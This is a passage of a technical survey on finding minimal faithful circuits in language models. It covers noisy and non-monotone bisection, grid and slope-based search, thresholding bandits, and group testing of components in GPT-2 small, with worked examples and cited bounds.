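In a real search, the error rate varies with circuit size. Far from the crossing, where F might be 0.3 or 0.99, even 70 prompts almost always show correctly whether F is above or below τ. Close to the crossing, F approaches τ and the error rate approaches 50%. Every search makes its later queries there, so most of the prompts go to the sizes where each prompt is least informative.

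Frazier and colleagues adapt probabilistic bisection by testing each size repeatedly until they can make a reliable decision. They keep a running count of passes minus failures and stop after m verdicts if the count is at least √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)) away from zero. The chance of a wrong decision is then at most γ/2, and the method doesn't require knowing the error rate in advance. The number of verdicts needed rises steeply near the crossing. With γ = 0.1, the count typically reaches the limit after about 32 verdicts at an error rate of 20%, about 230 at 37%, and about 67,000 at 49%.

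They prove that the median approaches the true crossing exponentially fast in the number of sizes tested. But the error shrinks only about as fast as 1/√T, where T is the total number of queries, so halving it takes roughly four times as many queries. If the search lands exactly where F equals τ, the test may never stop, so a practical version needs a limit on the number of prompts per size.

The search also needs a rule for sizes that reach that limit. The sensible rule is to accept any k whose F is within some tolerance of τ. Suppose τ is 0.85, and F is 0.849 at 700 components and 0.851 at 701. Classifying either size with a 5% error rate takes about 677,000 prompts. If the researcher only needs to classify circuits whose F is at least 0.02 from τ, about 1,700 prompts are enough. A difference of 0.001 in faithfulness has no practical meaning when published thresholds range from 0.80 to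 0.85.

A tolerance in F can correspond to a wide range of sizes if the curve is flat. Elimadi measured F = 0.87 at 1,000 edges and 0.90 at 4,000 in one GPT-2 model. With a threshold of 0.885 and a tolerance of 0.015, any size from 1,000 to 4,000 edges would be acceptable if the curve rises steadily between them. A paper that uses a tolerance should report it along with the size.

Karp and Kleinberg included the tolerance in the problem itself in 2007. In their model, n coins are ordered by increasing probability of heads, and the task is to find where this probability crosses a target, to within ε. For circuits, flipping coin k corresponds to testing size k on a fresh batch, and heads is a pass. If F rises with k, so does the chance of a pass. If the sampling error is also symmetric, that chance crosses one half where F crosses τ. Setting ε = 0.1 then means accepting a pass rate between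 40% and 60%, which for batches of 70 prompts corresponds to an F within about 0.015 of τ.

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) gives the number of queries noisy bisection takes. For a target of one half, the main term is log₂ n divided by I(½ − ε), and no algorithm can reliably use fewer queries when n is large. With n = 1,024 and ε = 0.1, the main term is 10/0.029, or about 344 queries of 70 prompts each.

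Gretta and Price's algorithm starts as ordinary probabilistic bisection, with p set to ½ − ε. If many neighbouring sizes have pass rates close to one half, the probability may keep shifting among them without concentrating on one, but the search then makes many of its queries at acceptable sizes. They prove that, after slightly more queries than the main term, at least a small fraction of the sizes visited are acceptable. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of visited sizes, picks candidates at regular intervals along the sorted list, and runs a second, much smaller search among those.

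In their simulations, this method outperformed voting when n was above about 1,000, and at n = 10⁹ voting needed 2.3 times as many queries. The advantage for circuits is probably smaller, since GPT-2 small has only 32,491 edges. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms did worse than voting. In one simulation with n = 1,000, their backtracking algorithm took more than 2.9 million queries, while the other methods took fewer than 6,000. Gretta and Price estimate that the better of these two algorithms would outperform voting only when n exceeds about 10 to the power of 10¹¹. For a model with about a thousand components, a researcher loses little by voting.

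### A confident answer to the wrong question

The original curve also passes at sizes from 120 to 300. On this curve, probabilistic bisection with equal starting probabilities tests 512, 704, 584 and 659, and the correct verdicts are the same as on the curve with a single crossing. As long as the search never tests a size between 120 and 300, it proceeds as it would on that curve. It will end with a probability of at least 99% on some crossing, usually 701, although the first crossing is at 120.

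The 99% is wrong because the algorithm assumes that the curve crosses the threshold only once. If the first crossing is at 120, the algorithm assumes that size 512 truly passes and has only a 20% chance of failing each test. But 512 lies in the dip and fails 80% of the time. The algorithm therefore counts each failure in the dip as strong evidence against a first crossing at 120, when it is no evidence at all. Frazier and colleagues state the single crossing as their first assumption, and *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) keeps it, though it allows the error rate to be unknown and to vary with location.

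The starting probabilities can determine which crossing the search finds. Someone who expects a small circuit might spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,024, so that each doubling of size, from 1–2 up to 512–1,024, is equally likely. The table compares the two choices when every verdict is correct.

| Starting probabilities | First four tests | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
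| Equal for every size | 512 fails, 704 passes, 584 fails, 659 fails | 701 |
| Equal for every doubling | 32 fails, 117 fails, 264 passes, 159 passes | 120 |

Both searches end with at least 99% probability on their answer. If the curve crossed the threshold only once, the starting probabilities would affect only how long the search takes.

Noise can also make a search end at the other crossing. In the second search, if the test at 264 wrongly fails, the next test is at 439, inside the dip, and correct verdicts from there lead to 701. In the first search, if the first two tests, at 512 and 320, both wrongly pass, the third is at 200, which truly passes. The chance of both errors is 4% at p = 0.2. A researcher who repeated the first search many times would get 701 nearly every time and would probably dismiss an occasional 120 as a failed run, although 120 is the smaller circuit and does pass.

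The safeguards in the other algorithms don't help either. Backtracking retests the ends of the current range, and Gu and Xu's algorithm retests the candidate and its neighbour. At 700 and 701, the smaller circuit fails these tests and the larger one passes, as would happen at any upward crossing. Counting the verdicts that contradict the final answer doesn't help because, in a search that stays above 300, about 20% of all verdicts contradict a crossing at 701, as expected from the assumed error rate.

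A coarse grid can still reveal the dip, as it did without noise. Testing 256 and 512 on fresh prompts until one verdict leads by five takes about 17 queries in total at p = 0.2, with a 0.1% chance of error for each size. If 256 passes and 512 fails, the researcher needs a search that does not assume monotonicity. If both fail, a passing range could still lie between or below them, so the 99% still covers only sampling noise. A confidence statement about the minimal size must also account for the untested part of the curve.

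## Searching without assuming a monotone curve

Without monotonicity, a test at one size gives no information about any other size. Proving that m is the first crossing requires a failing test at every smaller size, and proving that m is the stable crossing requires a passing test at every larger size. In the 1,024-component example, this takes 120 tests for the first crossing and 324 for the stable crossing, compared with 10 for bisection. Assumptions weaker than monotonicity can greatly reduce these numbers. When counting tests, we again assume at first that every verdict is correct.

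### The price of a proof

Suppose a researcher reports a first crossing of 120 without having tested size 75. Imagine two models whose circuits give the same result at every size except 75, where one passes and the other fails. All the researcher's tests come out the same on both models, so the researcher reports 120 for both and is wrong about one of them. The argument works for any skipped size below 120, even if the researcher chose each test in light of the earlier results. Two models that differ only at size 900 show in the same way that nobody can prove a stable crossing of 701 while skipping a larger size. (The full model is an exception, because it passes by definition.)

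*The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) uses a similar argument for continuous functions. It compares a function that is zero everywhere with one that is zero except for a small bump. An algorithm that never evaluates a point inside the bump can't distinguish the two.

Testing sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on until one passes finds the first crossing and proves that no smaller circuit on the ranking passes. No proof can use fewer tests, and the scan is practical when the circuit is small. In the GPT-2 model for which Elimadi measured F = 0.87 at 1,000 edges, the first crossing for τ = 0.85 is at most 1,000, so the scan takes at most 1,000 evaluations. If the stable crossing were also 1,000, proving it would take more than 31,000 evaluations, because it requires testing every larger circuit on the ranking.

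### If passing stretches are wide

A passing stretch is a run of consecutive sizes that all pass. The example has two, one of 181 sizes and one of 324. If every passing stretch has at least w sizes, a researcher who tests every w-th size will test at least one size in each stretch.

The smallest grid size that passes must be in the first passing stretch, because that stretch contains a grid size and nothing below the stretch passes. The previous grid size fails, so the first crossing is one of the w sizes after it, up to and including the passing grid size. Among these sizes, circuits fail below the crossing and pass from there on, so ordinary bisection finds it exactly. The table gives the number of tests on the example curve for several values of w.

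| Assumed w | Grid tests until one passes | Tests inside the cell | Total | Grid sizes below 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 102 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1,023 |

For any w in the first three rows, the search returns 120 in nine tests, one fewer than bisection took to return 701. The last column gives the number of tests the grid needs when no size below the full model passes. Choosing different sizes to test can't save many tests, because any w consecutive untested sizes could contain a whole passing stretch.

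Finding the stable crossing depends instead on the width of the failing stretches. If each covers at least 400 sizes, as the dip in the example does, one can step down from the full model 400 sizes at a time. In the example, the first step reaches size 624, which fails, and bisection between 624 and 1,024 finds the crossing at 701 after nine more tests.

A search's log doesn't show when w was too large. If circuits with 30 to 60 components also passed, the search with w = 100 would run the same nine tests, get the same results and still return 120. There is also no general reason to expect passing stretches in a transformer to be wide. A stretch can be one size wide if one component lifts F to τ and the next lowers it back below τ. If F is already close to τ, both effects can be tiny. A narrow stretch that rises far above τ would need two large opposite effects in a row, which suggests a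 different assumption.

### If the curve has a limited slope

Suppose adding one component never changes F by more than L. If a circuit's F is below τ by d, then every size less than d/L from that circuit's size must also fail. A measurement far below the threshold therefore rules out many neighbouring sizes.

Say F rises in a straight line from 0 for the empty circuit to 0.85 at 120 components, and L is 0.01. The search for the first crossing goes as follows:

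1. The empty circuit is 0.85 below τ, which rules out sizes 1 to 84.
2. At size 85, F is 0.602. The shortfall of 0.248 rules out sizes up to 109.
3. At size 110, F is 0.779, which rules out sizes up to 117.
4. At size 118, F is 0.836, which rules out 119.
5. Size 120 passes.

These four measurements (the empty circuit doesn't have to be measured) prove that 120 is the first crossing, regardless of the curve's shape above it. How many measurements this saves depends heavily on L.

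| Largest change per component, L | Tests to prove a first crossing of 120 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 38 |
| no limit | 120 |

Slope helps less with the stable crossing, because a failing circuit can be 0.85 below τ, or further if F is negative, but a circuit that matches the model exactly is only 0.15 above it. With L = 0.01, a measurement of F = 1 covers 31 sizes. The sizes just below the full model need no test, because the full model has F = 1 by definition. If F never exceeds 1 from size 701 up, covering the remaining sizes in that range takes at least 10 tests at L = 0.01 and at least 46 at L = 0.05.

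L is hard to determine. In Elimadi's measurements, F rose from 0.13 at 128 edges to 0.73 at 512, an average of 0.0016 per edge, but a single name mover or a crucial edge from the input could change F by far more. The largest step measured between neighbouring sizes is only a lower bound on L. Using a larger L among the top-ranked components, where big effects are most likely, makes the assumption safer, but a badly estimated score can still put an important component far down the ranking.

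Noise also shrinks the excluded range. In the earlier example, the standard error of F was 0.011 with 2,000 prompts. Subtracting three standard errors from the shortfall at size 85 leaves 0.215, which rules out the next 21 sizes instead of the next 24.

A limit on the slope also implies a minimum width for any stretch of passing sizes that rises well above the threshold. With L = 0.01, a stretch that reaches F = 0.90 includes at least five passing sizes on each side of its peak, or 11 in all. A grid with a spacing of 11 takes 93 tests and can miss only circuits that pass by less than 0.05. Missing them may be acceptable, since published thresholds differ by that much.

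Bachoc and colleagues' Bisect and Approximate algorithms apply slope-based exclusion to the whole range. The simplest version measures the function at the centre of each cell, discards the cell if the value is too far from the target level, and halves the cells that remain. It finds every crossing. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations grows at least as fast as for an even grid, because a curve can stay near the level throughout. For smooth one-dimensional curves that spend little of their length near the level, it grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. Exclusion will therefore save the most evaluations when a faithfulness curve crosses τ steeply and the fewest when it levels off close to τ.

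### Even and geometric grids

An evenly spaced grid tests at least one size in every passing stretch wider than the grid spacing, as it does for dips. A geometric grid, where each size is r times the previous one, tests at least one size in any stretch whose last size is at least r times its first.

On the example curve, testing powers of two gives a failure at 64 and a pass at 128, so the first crossing is somewhere from 65 to 128 if no size below 64 passes. Bisection between the two takes six more tests and returns 120. But if the first stretch of passing sizes ran from 130 to 250, sizes 128 and 256 would both fail and the grid would miss the whole stretch. Multiplying by √2 instead of 2 adds a test at 181, which falls within that stretch, but roughly doubles the number of tests to 20.

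An even grid of about 20 tests, spaced 50 apart, would find a stretch from 600 to 660 that the √2 grid misses because it jumps from 512 to 724. However, the even grid would miss a stretch from 10 to 40, where the √2 grid has several test points.

For small circuits in large models, the geometric grid is usually the better choice. On GPT-2 small, 30 tests are enough to cover all 32,491 edges if each size is √2 times the last. Thirty evenly spaced tests would be more than 1,000 edges apart, so none would fall in the 1–2% range that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. Elimadi's comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained models also uses widely spaced, roughly geometric sizes. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, each size is 2 to 2.5 times the last. On GPT-2 small it tests about 325 edges and then about 650, so it would miss a circuit that passed only between 330 and 640 edges.

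A failing grid size followed by a passing one proves only that at least one upward crossing lies between them. An earlier crossing might have been missed, since a passing stretch can fit between two failing grid sizes. Bisection can also miss the first of several crossings within an interval. If circuits with 70 to 75 components passed as well, bisection from 64 to 128 would still test 96 first, move up because 96 fails, and return 120.

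### Scanning with noisy verdicts

When verdicts are noisy, finding a narrow stretch takes more queries as well as a finer grid. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (Graf and Thuot, 2026) studies a function that is constant except for sudden jumps and can be measured only with noise. If every verdict in the running example is wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a pass is a function of this kind. It is 20% up to size 119, 80% from 120 to 300, 20% from 301 to 700, and 80% above 700.

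The algorithm starts with a coarse scan at several scales. It divides the range into 2, 4, 8 and more equal intervals, measures at both ends of each, and marks an interval if the two measurements differ by more than noise could explain. It keeps the shortest marked intervals, locates a jump inside each by binary search with backtracking, and verifies each candidate by measuring on both sides of it. If verification fails, it doubles the budget and starts again.

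The verification step matters for faithfulness curves. Graf and Thuot point out that many small jumps inside an interval can add up to a large difference between its ends, and then the binary search may not settle on a real jump. If F rises gradually, most marked intervals will contain only these small jumps. Applying the method to pass/fail verdicts reduces the problem, because the chance of a pass changes quickly wherever F crosses τ steeply.

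Finding a stretch takes 1/(sΔ²) queries, up to constants and logarithms, where s is its width as a share of the whole range and Δ is the size of the jump. Once the scan has found a stretch, locating its edge takes about 1/Δ² queries, times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the precision. Finding a stretch of 10 sizes therefore takes about 18 times as many queries as finding one of 181, but locating its edge afterwards takes no more. In simulations with two opposite jumps, the number of queries fell roughly in proportion to 1/s as the stretch widened.

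Graf and Thuot also prove a lower bound that matches these measurement counts when the task is to find every jump. The argument is the same as the one about size 75, except that the measurements are noisy. A stretch of width s could be in any of about 1/s places, and an algorithm has to take enough measurements in each place to detect it.

The user has to choose in advance how many jumps to look for. The example has three, at 120, 301 and 701. If the user asks for one, the algorithm may return 701, since any real jump counts as a success. If the user asks for four, it will probably never stop. Graf and Thuot suggest setting a minimum for sΔ² instead of a number of jumps, so that the user chooses how narrow or shallow a stretch they are willing to miss.

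### What monotonicity is worth

Statisticians have measured how much knowing a curve's shape helps in thresholding bandit problems. A bandit is a set of options, or arms, that each return noisy values around an unknown mean. The task is to decide which means are above a threshold. For circuits, each size is an arm with mean F, and running one prompt gives one noisy value.

Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, studied a closely related problem from early drug trials, where the aim is to find the dose whose toxicity is nearest to a target. Toxicity increases with dose, and they compared algorithms that use this fact with algorithms that don't. The table shows the average number of samples that one of their algorithms needed.

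| Mean toxicities | Target | Order unknown | Order known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 5 | 1 | 3,913 | 483 |
| 1, 2, 2.5 | 1.55 | 3,064 | 2,959 |

In the first problem, the dose at 1.1 is nearest to the target. An algorithm that doesn't use the order of the doses has to rule out the next three separately, whereas one that does can concentrate on the immediate neighbours. In the second problem, the two best candidates lie on either side of the target at similar distances, so their order hardly helps decide which is nearer. Assuming monotonicity reduced the number of samples by 88% in the first problem and 3% in the second.

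Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, derive formulas that help explain why the saving varies so much. Let Δₖ be the distance between F(k) and τ. If the curve is unrestricted, the number of samples needed for a small chance of misclassifying any size is proportional to the sum of 1/Δₖ² over all sizes. If the curve is monotone, the number is proportional to 1/Δₖ² for the size whose F(k) is closest to τ.

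When all 1,024 sizes are equally far from τ, the unrestricted problem takes about 1,024 times as many samples as the monotone one, ignoring constants. If one size is 0.001 from τ and all the others are 0.2 away, the sum is 1,025,575 and its largest term is 1,000,000, so monotonicity reduces the number of samples by less than 3%. *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025) likewise finds that, on a strictly monotone curve, the unavoidable regret depends only on the arms next to the threshold, though its algorithms require specifying in advance whether the curve rises or falls.

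Few people need to classify a size that is 0.001 from τ. *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Cheshire, Menard and Carpentier, 2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, therefore weights each mistake by its distance from the threshold. It derives how the largest mistake shrinks with the number of samples T when there are K arms. The last column of the table converts these rates into the samples needed for equal accuracy at K = 1,024, ignoring constants.

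| Shape of the curve | Typical size of the largest mistake | Samples relative to monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | √(K log K / T) | 1,024 |
| Single peak | √(K / T) | 148 |
| Monotone | √(log K / T) | 1 |
| Concave | √(log log K / T) | 0.3 |

A concave curve is one on which each added component raises F by no more than the one before. It may be surprising that a curve with a single peak takes so many evaluations to search, since it only rises and then falls. The proof uses curves on which one size passes and all the others fail, so the peak can be anywhere and results at other sizes don't show where it is. Cheshire and colleagues note that methods like binary search work well again when the peak can't be this isolated, which agrees with the calculation for wide stretches.

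The single-peak rate often doesn't apply to circuits. As with signed ranking, a curve with a single peak can't drop below τ after reaching it, because the full model passes, so ordinary bisection is safe. The single-peak rate applies when a researcher looks for a range of passing sizes below a size that fails. For instance, below size 512, the example curve could rise to one peak between 120 and 300 and then fall. Cheshire and colleagues' algorithm for such a curve first uses a quarter of its budget to look for the peak, then searches for the crossing on each side of it. This is sensible for circuits too, because a high F among the failing sizes is a clue to where a smaller passing circuit might be.

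### A recommended order of search

For a first crossing, a reasonable compromise between bisection and a full scan has three steps:

1. Scan the whole range with a geometric grid and record F at every size. Powers of two take 10 tests on the example.
2. Take the smallest passing grid size and bisect between it and the failing size below. This takes six tests and returns 120. With noisy verdicts, the methods from the previous section work inside this cell, provided it contains only one crossing.
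3. Test randomly chosen sizes below the answer.

The first two steps leave 107 of the 119 smaller sizes untested. If 25 of these, chosen at random, all fail, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than 10 of the 107 pass. That makes 41 tests in total. Testing all 107 could prove that 120 is the first crossing. This would take 123 tests in total, which may be worth the effort when the answer is this small.

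Spot checks are especially useful after ordinary bisection. Of the 700 sizes below bisection's answer of 701, 181 pass, or about 26%. Doubling the number of tests by adding ten at random sizes below 701 would reveal the error about 95% of the time.

Random tests are poor at finding a single passing size. Meister and Nietert (2021), in *Learning with Comparison Feedback*, calculate that T independent random queries among n positions all miss a given position with probability (1 − 1/n)^T. With 700 sizes and 10 queries, the chance of missing the passing size is 98.6%. Reducing that chance to 25% takes about 970 queries, more than testing every size once, because independent draws often repeat. Spot checks should therefore never repeat a size, which reduces the number of queries needed for the same 25% chance to 525.

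More of the checks should go to failing sizes with F close to τ and to wide gaps in the grid. At an error rate of 20%, about 5 of the 25 checks will pass by mistake, so each apparent pass needs retesting on fresh prompts. If a size passes again, it becomes the new upper end, and the search continues below it.

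## Testing components in groups

A search along one ranking can find only circuits made of the top k components in that ranking. Group testing looks for the important components directly, by ablating many components at once. When few components matter, it can replace tens of thousands of single ablations with a few hundred tests. Its standard form assumes that components don't back each other up or cancel each other out, but transformer components do both.

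### Important components and positive groups

Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 to screen American conscripts for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several men and tests the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the group, while a positive result means at least one man is infected.

The equivalent test on a network ablates every component in a group and leaves the rest intact. The result is positive if F falls below τ. Each point on the faithfulness curve comes from such a test, with the n − k lowest-ranked components as the group.

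In standard group testing, a test is positive exactly when the group contains at least one important component. If a network obeyed this rule, a circuit would pass exactly when it contained every important component, so the smallest passing circuit would be the set of all d important components. The pass/fail test would be monotone, and both crossings on any ranking would equal the rank of the lowest-ranked important component. If 20 components were important and the lowest-ranked of them were 701st, bisection would correctly return 701, while group testing would return 20.

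### The fewest tests that can suffice

There are C(n, d) ways to choose d important components from n. A series of T tests, each positive or negative, can produce at most 2^T different sequences of results. A method that is always right needs a different sequence for every possible set, so

T ≥ log₂ C(n, d).

For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this counting bound is 239 tests if 20 edges are important and about 6,400 if 1,000 are. The bound grows roughly as d log₂(n/d), so it depends much more on the number of important edges than on the size of the model.

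Accepting some risk of error hardly lowers the bound. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019), a survey of the field, gives 2^T / C(n, d) as the highest possible chance of success with T tests. With 229 tests for 20 important edges, ten fewer than the bound, that chance is about 0.1%. *Adaptive Group Testing as Channel Coding with Feedback* (Aldridge, 2012) shows that choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't lower the bound either.

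Choosing each test based on earlier results makes the bound much easier to reach. If a researcher fixes all the tests in advance so that they can run in parallel, and requires the result to always be correct, the number of tests grows roughly as d². For 1,000 important edges in GPT-2 small, the bounds in the survey imply that this design saves essentially no tests compared with testing every edge separately.

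### Splitting a group step by step

The basic adaptive method is binary splitting:

1. Test the whole group. If the result is negative, stop, because nothing in the group is important.
2. If one component is left, it is important. Otherwise, test half of the group.
3. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, continue with the other half, which must contain an important component. Return to step 2.

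After finding one important component, the method starts again on the components whose status is still unknown. Suppose there are 16 components and numbers 6 and 11 are important.

| Test | Components ablated | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | positive | at least one is important |
| 2 | 1–8 | positive | one lies in 1–8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | negative | one lies in 5–8 |
| 4 | 5–6 | positive | one lies in 5–6 |
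| 5 | 5 | negative | 6 is important |
| 6 | 7–16 | positive | another lies in 7–16 |
| 7 | 7–11 | positive | one lies in 7–11 |
| 8 | 7–8 | negative | one lies in 9–11 |
| 9 | 9 | negative | one lies in 10–11 |
| 10 | 10 | negative | 11 is important |
| 11 | 12–16 | negative | there are no more |

This takes 11 tests instead of 16. The counting bound is 7, for someone who knows in advance that exactly two components are important.

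On a large model, starting each round by testing all the remaining components together wastes tests, because a very large group is almost certain to be positive. Hwang's improvement, which Aldridge and colleagues describe, first divides the components into about d blocks and then splits each block separately. The table shows the methods applied to GPT-2 small, with block sizes rounded to powers of two.

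| Method | 20 important edges | 1,000 important edges |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | 239 | about 6,400 |
| Splitting within blocks | at most 252 | at most 7,016 |
| Splitting from the whole set each time | at most 321 | at most 16,001 |
| Dorfman's method: test pools, then every member of positive pools | about 1,600 | about 11,400 |
| One edge at a time | 32,491 | 32,491 |

Splitting within blocks comes close to the bound in both cases. The saving shrinks as the share of important components grows. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof by Riccio and Colbourn that no method that is always right can beat individual testing once that share reaches 36.9%. Grouping would therefore have no advantage if 701 of 1,024 components (68%) were important.

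### The cost of noisy tests

Each test again uses a finite sample of prompts, so its result can be wrong. If results are wrong 20% of the time, each one gives at most 0.278 bits of information, as in noisy bisection. Finding 20 important edges in GPT-2 small requires about 239 bits, so it takes at least about 239/0.278, or 860, tests.

The simplest way to handle the noise is to repeat each test on fresh prompts until one verdict leads the other by a set margin. To keep the total error at or below 1% across up to 252 tests, that margin has to be eight, which takes about 13 repeats per test on average. The total is about 3,400 tests, or 1.5 million prompt runs at 443 prompts each. Testing edges one at a time to the same standard would take about 600,000 tests. Group testing therefore saves a lot of computation compared with exact single-edge ablation, but not compared with edge attribution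 patching, which scores all the edges at once.

More efficient methods replace the splitting step with a noisy binary search. Gretta and Price mention an implementation that uses one of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms, but voting takes fewer queries at any practical size.

Noise also makes more tests necessary, and the number of extra tests grows with the size of the circuit. One method in the survey first finds an approximate set of d important items, then retests each of them a number of times proportional to log d. When important items make up a large enough share of the total, these retests account for most of the testing, and the information gained per test falls towards zero regardless of the number of rounds.

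### Counting without identifying

A claim about circuit size requires only the number of important components, and estimating that number can take far fewer tests than finding the components. If ℓ is a guess at the number, each component is included in a random group with probability 1 − 2^(−1/ℓ). A group then misses all d important components, and so tests negative, with probability 2^(−d/ℓ), which is 1/2 if the guess is right.

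For ℓ = 20 in GPT-2 small, each group contains about 3.4% of the edges, or 1,107. The share of groups that are positive is 29% if 10 edges are important, 50% if 20 are, and 75% if 40 are. If 60 of 100 groups are positive, the estimated number of important edges is −20 log₂ 0.4, or about 26.

A first guess takes only a few tests. *Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* (Bshouty, Bshouty-Hurani and colleagues, 2017) improves an earlier method that starts at ℓ = 4 and squares the guess each time (16, 256, 65,536) until a group tests negative. With 1,000 important edges, the first three groups are almost always positive and the fourth is almost always negative. A binary search over the exponent then narrows the guess, and a final batch of random groups refines it.

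The number of tests depends heavily on whether the estimate may occasionally be wrong. In the table, δ is the allowed chance of failure, ε is the allowed relative error, and logarithms are to base 2. O(x) means at most a constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. The term log* n is the number of times one must take logarithms, starting from n, before the result is very small. It is 4 for GPT-2 small under the definition Bshouty and colleagues use.

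| Goal | Enough tests | Tests that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, δ below 1/n | d log(n/d) | d log(n/d) |
| Exact count, failure δ | d log(d/δ) | lower bound depends on δ |
| Within 1 ± ε, always right | d log((1 − ε)n/d) + O(d) | d log((1 − ε)n/d) − O(d) |
| Within 1 ± ε, failure δ, average number of tests | (1 − δ) log log d + O((1/ε²) log(1/δ)), up to smaller terms | (1 − δ) log log d, and Ω((1/ε) log(1/δ)) |
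| Within 1 ± ε, failure δ, largest number of tests | log* n + log log d + O((1/ε²) log(1/δ)), up to smaller terms | log log d − 1, and Ω((1/ε) log(1/δ)) |
| Within a constant factor, failure at most 1/3, tests fixed in advance | O(log n) | Ω(log n) |

The exact counts come from *Optimal Randomized Group Testing Algorithm to Determine the Number of Defectives* (2020), and the next three rows come from Bshouty and colleagues. The lower bound in the last row comes from *A Tight Lower Bound of Ω(log n) for the Estimation* (Bshouty and Harcos, 2023). Guaranteeing a correct count, even an approximate one, takes about as much work as finding every important component.

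For an estimate that may fail, log log d is only 3.3 for 1,000 important edges, and nearly all the tests go toward making the estimate precise. With 100 random groups at a well-chosen ℓ, the estimate has a standard error of about 14%, so a 95% interval extends about 28% either way. That takes far fewer tests than the 7,016 that may be needed to find 1,000 edges. The estimate is a poor choice for 20 edges, because splitting can identify them exactly in 252 tests.

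Counting the important components exactly can take even more tests. An algorithm by Cheng, which Aldridge and colleagues describe, needs at most 4d(⌈c log₂ d + c⌉ + 2) tests to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/d^(c−1). For d = 20 important components and a 95% chance of success (c = 2), the limit is 1,040 tests. This limit doesn't depend on n, the total number of components, so the algorithm is useful only for models with far more components than GPT-2 small.

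Most of this theory assumes noiseless tests. If each test result is wrong 20% of the time and the researcher knows that rate, the share of groups that test positive changes only 60% as much with d. Estimating d with the same precision then takes about 2.8 times as many random groups.

### Backup components hide each other

When two components back each other up, neither is important by the standard rule, but a group containing both tests positive. Binary splitting can then return a component unrelated to the task.

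Suppose that in a group of four components, 2 and 3 are backups for each other, and 1 and 4 are irrelevant. The test of all four is positive. The test of 1 and 2 is negative, so under the method's rules 3 or 4 must be important. The test of 3 is also negative, so the method labels 4 important without testing it alone.

The researcher can expose the error with one more test, by ablating together all the components that the method classified as unimportant. If the model passes, the remaining components form a passing circuit, so their number is an upper bound on the smallest size whether or not the standard rule holds. In this case the model fails, because the ablation removes both component 2 and component 3.

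Testing random groups of different sizes also reveals backups. Under the standard rule, every value of ℓ should give the same estimate of d, apart from sampling error. Estimates that rise with group size are a sign that components matter jointly. For example, with ten separate backup pairs and no other important components, groups designed for ℓ = 20 imply about 0.3 important components, while the larger groups designed for ℓ = 2 imply about 2.6. Both estimates are far too low, because the smallest passing circuit has 10 components, one from each pair.

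### Edges as logic gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe redundancy with three kinds of gate, according to how several edges into one receiving unit combine:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if every edge remains.
- In an OR gate, one remaining edge is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately, and the effect shrinks with every edge removed.

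Together, two opposite interventions distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. Noising starts from the intact model and ablates edges, which finds AND and ADDER edges but fails to find complete OR gates. Denoising starts from the fully corrupted model and restores clean edges, which finds OR and ADDER edges but fails to find complete AND gates. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

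The classification was checked on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two random edges into the same receiver, 30 times per receiver, and measuring the change in the model's output probabilities. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

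According to this account, the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. In an invented model with 40 AND edges, 40 ADDER edges and 20 OR gates of two edges each, the full mechanism has 120 edges and the smallest faithful circuit has 100. Testing one edge at a time from the intact model finds only the 80 AND and ADDER edges, and a circuit made of those would omit both inputs to every OR gate. Chen and colleagues recovered nearly equal numbers of all three kinds of edge with a greedy search, so the equal proportions in this example are plausible.

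OR gates also make the choice of minimal circuit arbitrary, because which backup is included can depend on the order of an ACDC search or the initial values of a learned mask. Chen and colleagues compared 1,000-edge circuits from 30 random seeds. When they combined denoising with noising in Edge Pruning, the average number of edge differences between two circuits fell by about 90 on indirect object identification. Circuit size can therefore be stable even if every run selects a different set of edges.

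Combining the two interventions requires only about two tests per edge, or 64,982 for GPT-2 small, whereas testing every pair of edges takes 528 million. But it doesn't find all redundancy. Suppose a unit works if either of two edges remains, and the output also requires a second unit. Ablating one of the edges has no effect because the other keeps the unit working, and restoring it alone has no effect because the second unit is still off. Chen and colleagues assume that the receiver connects directly to the output, which excludes this case. They also acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover XOR gates, like those in Hadad and colleagues' network.

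A search designed to find a backup pair can do so with few group tests. It keeps intact every component that matters alone and puts the rest in any order. Bisection then finds the shortest initial stretch whose joint ablation makes the model fail. The last component in that stretch belongs to a pair. With that component still ablated, a second bisection over the components before it finds its partner. For GPT-2 small, this takes at most about 30 tests. The method works only if ablating more components never repairs the model.

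### Small effects and opposing components

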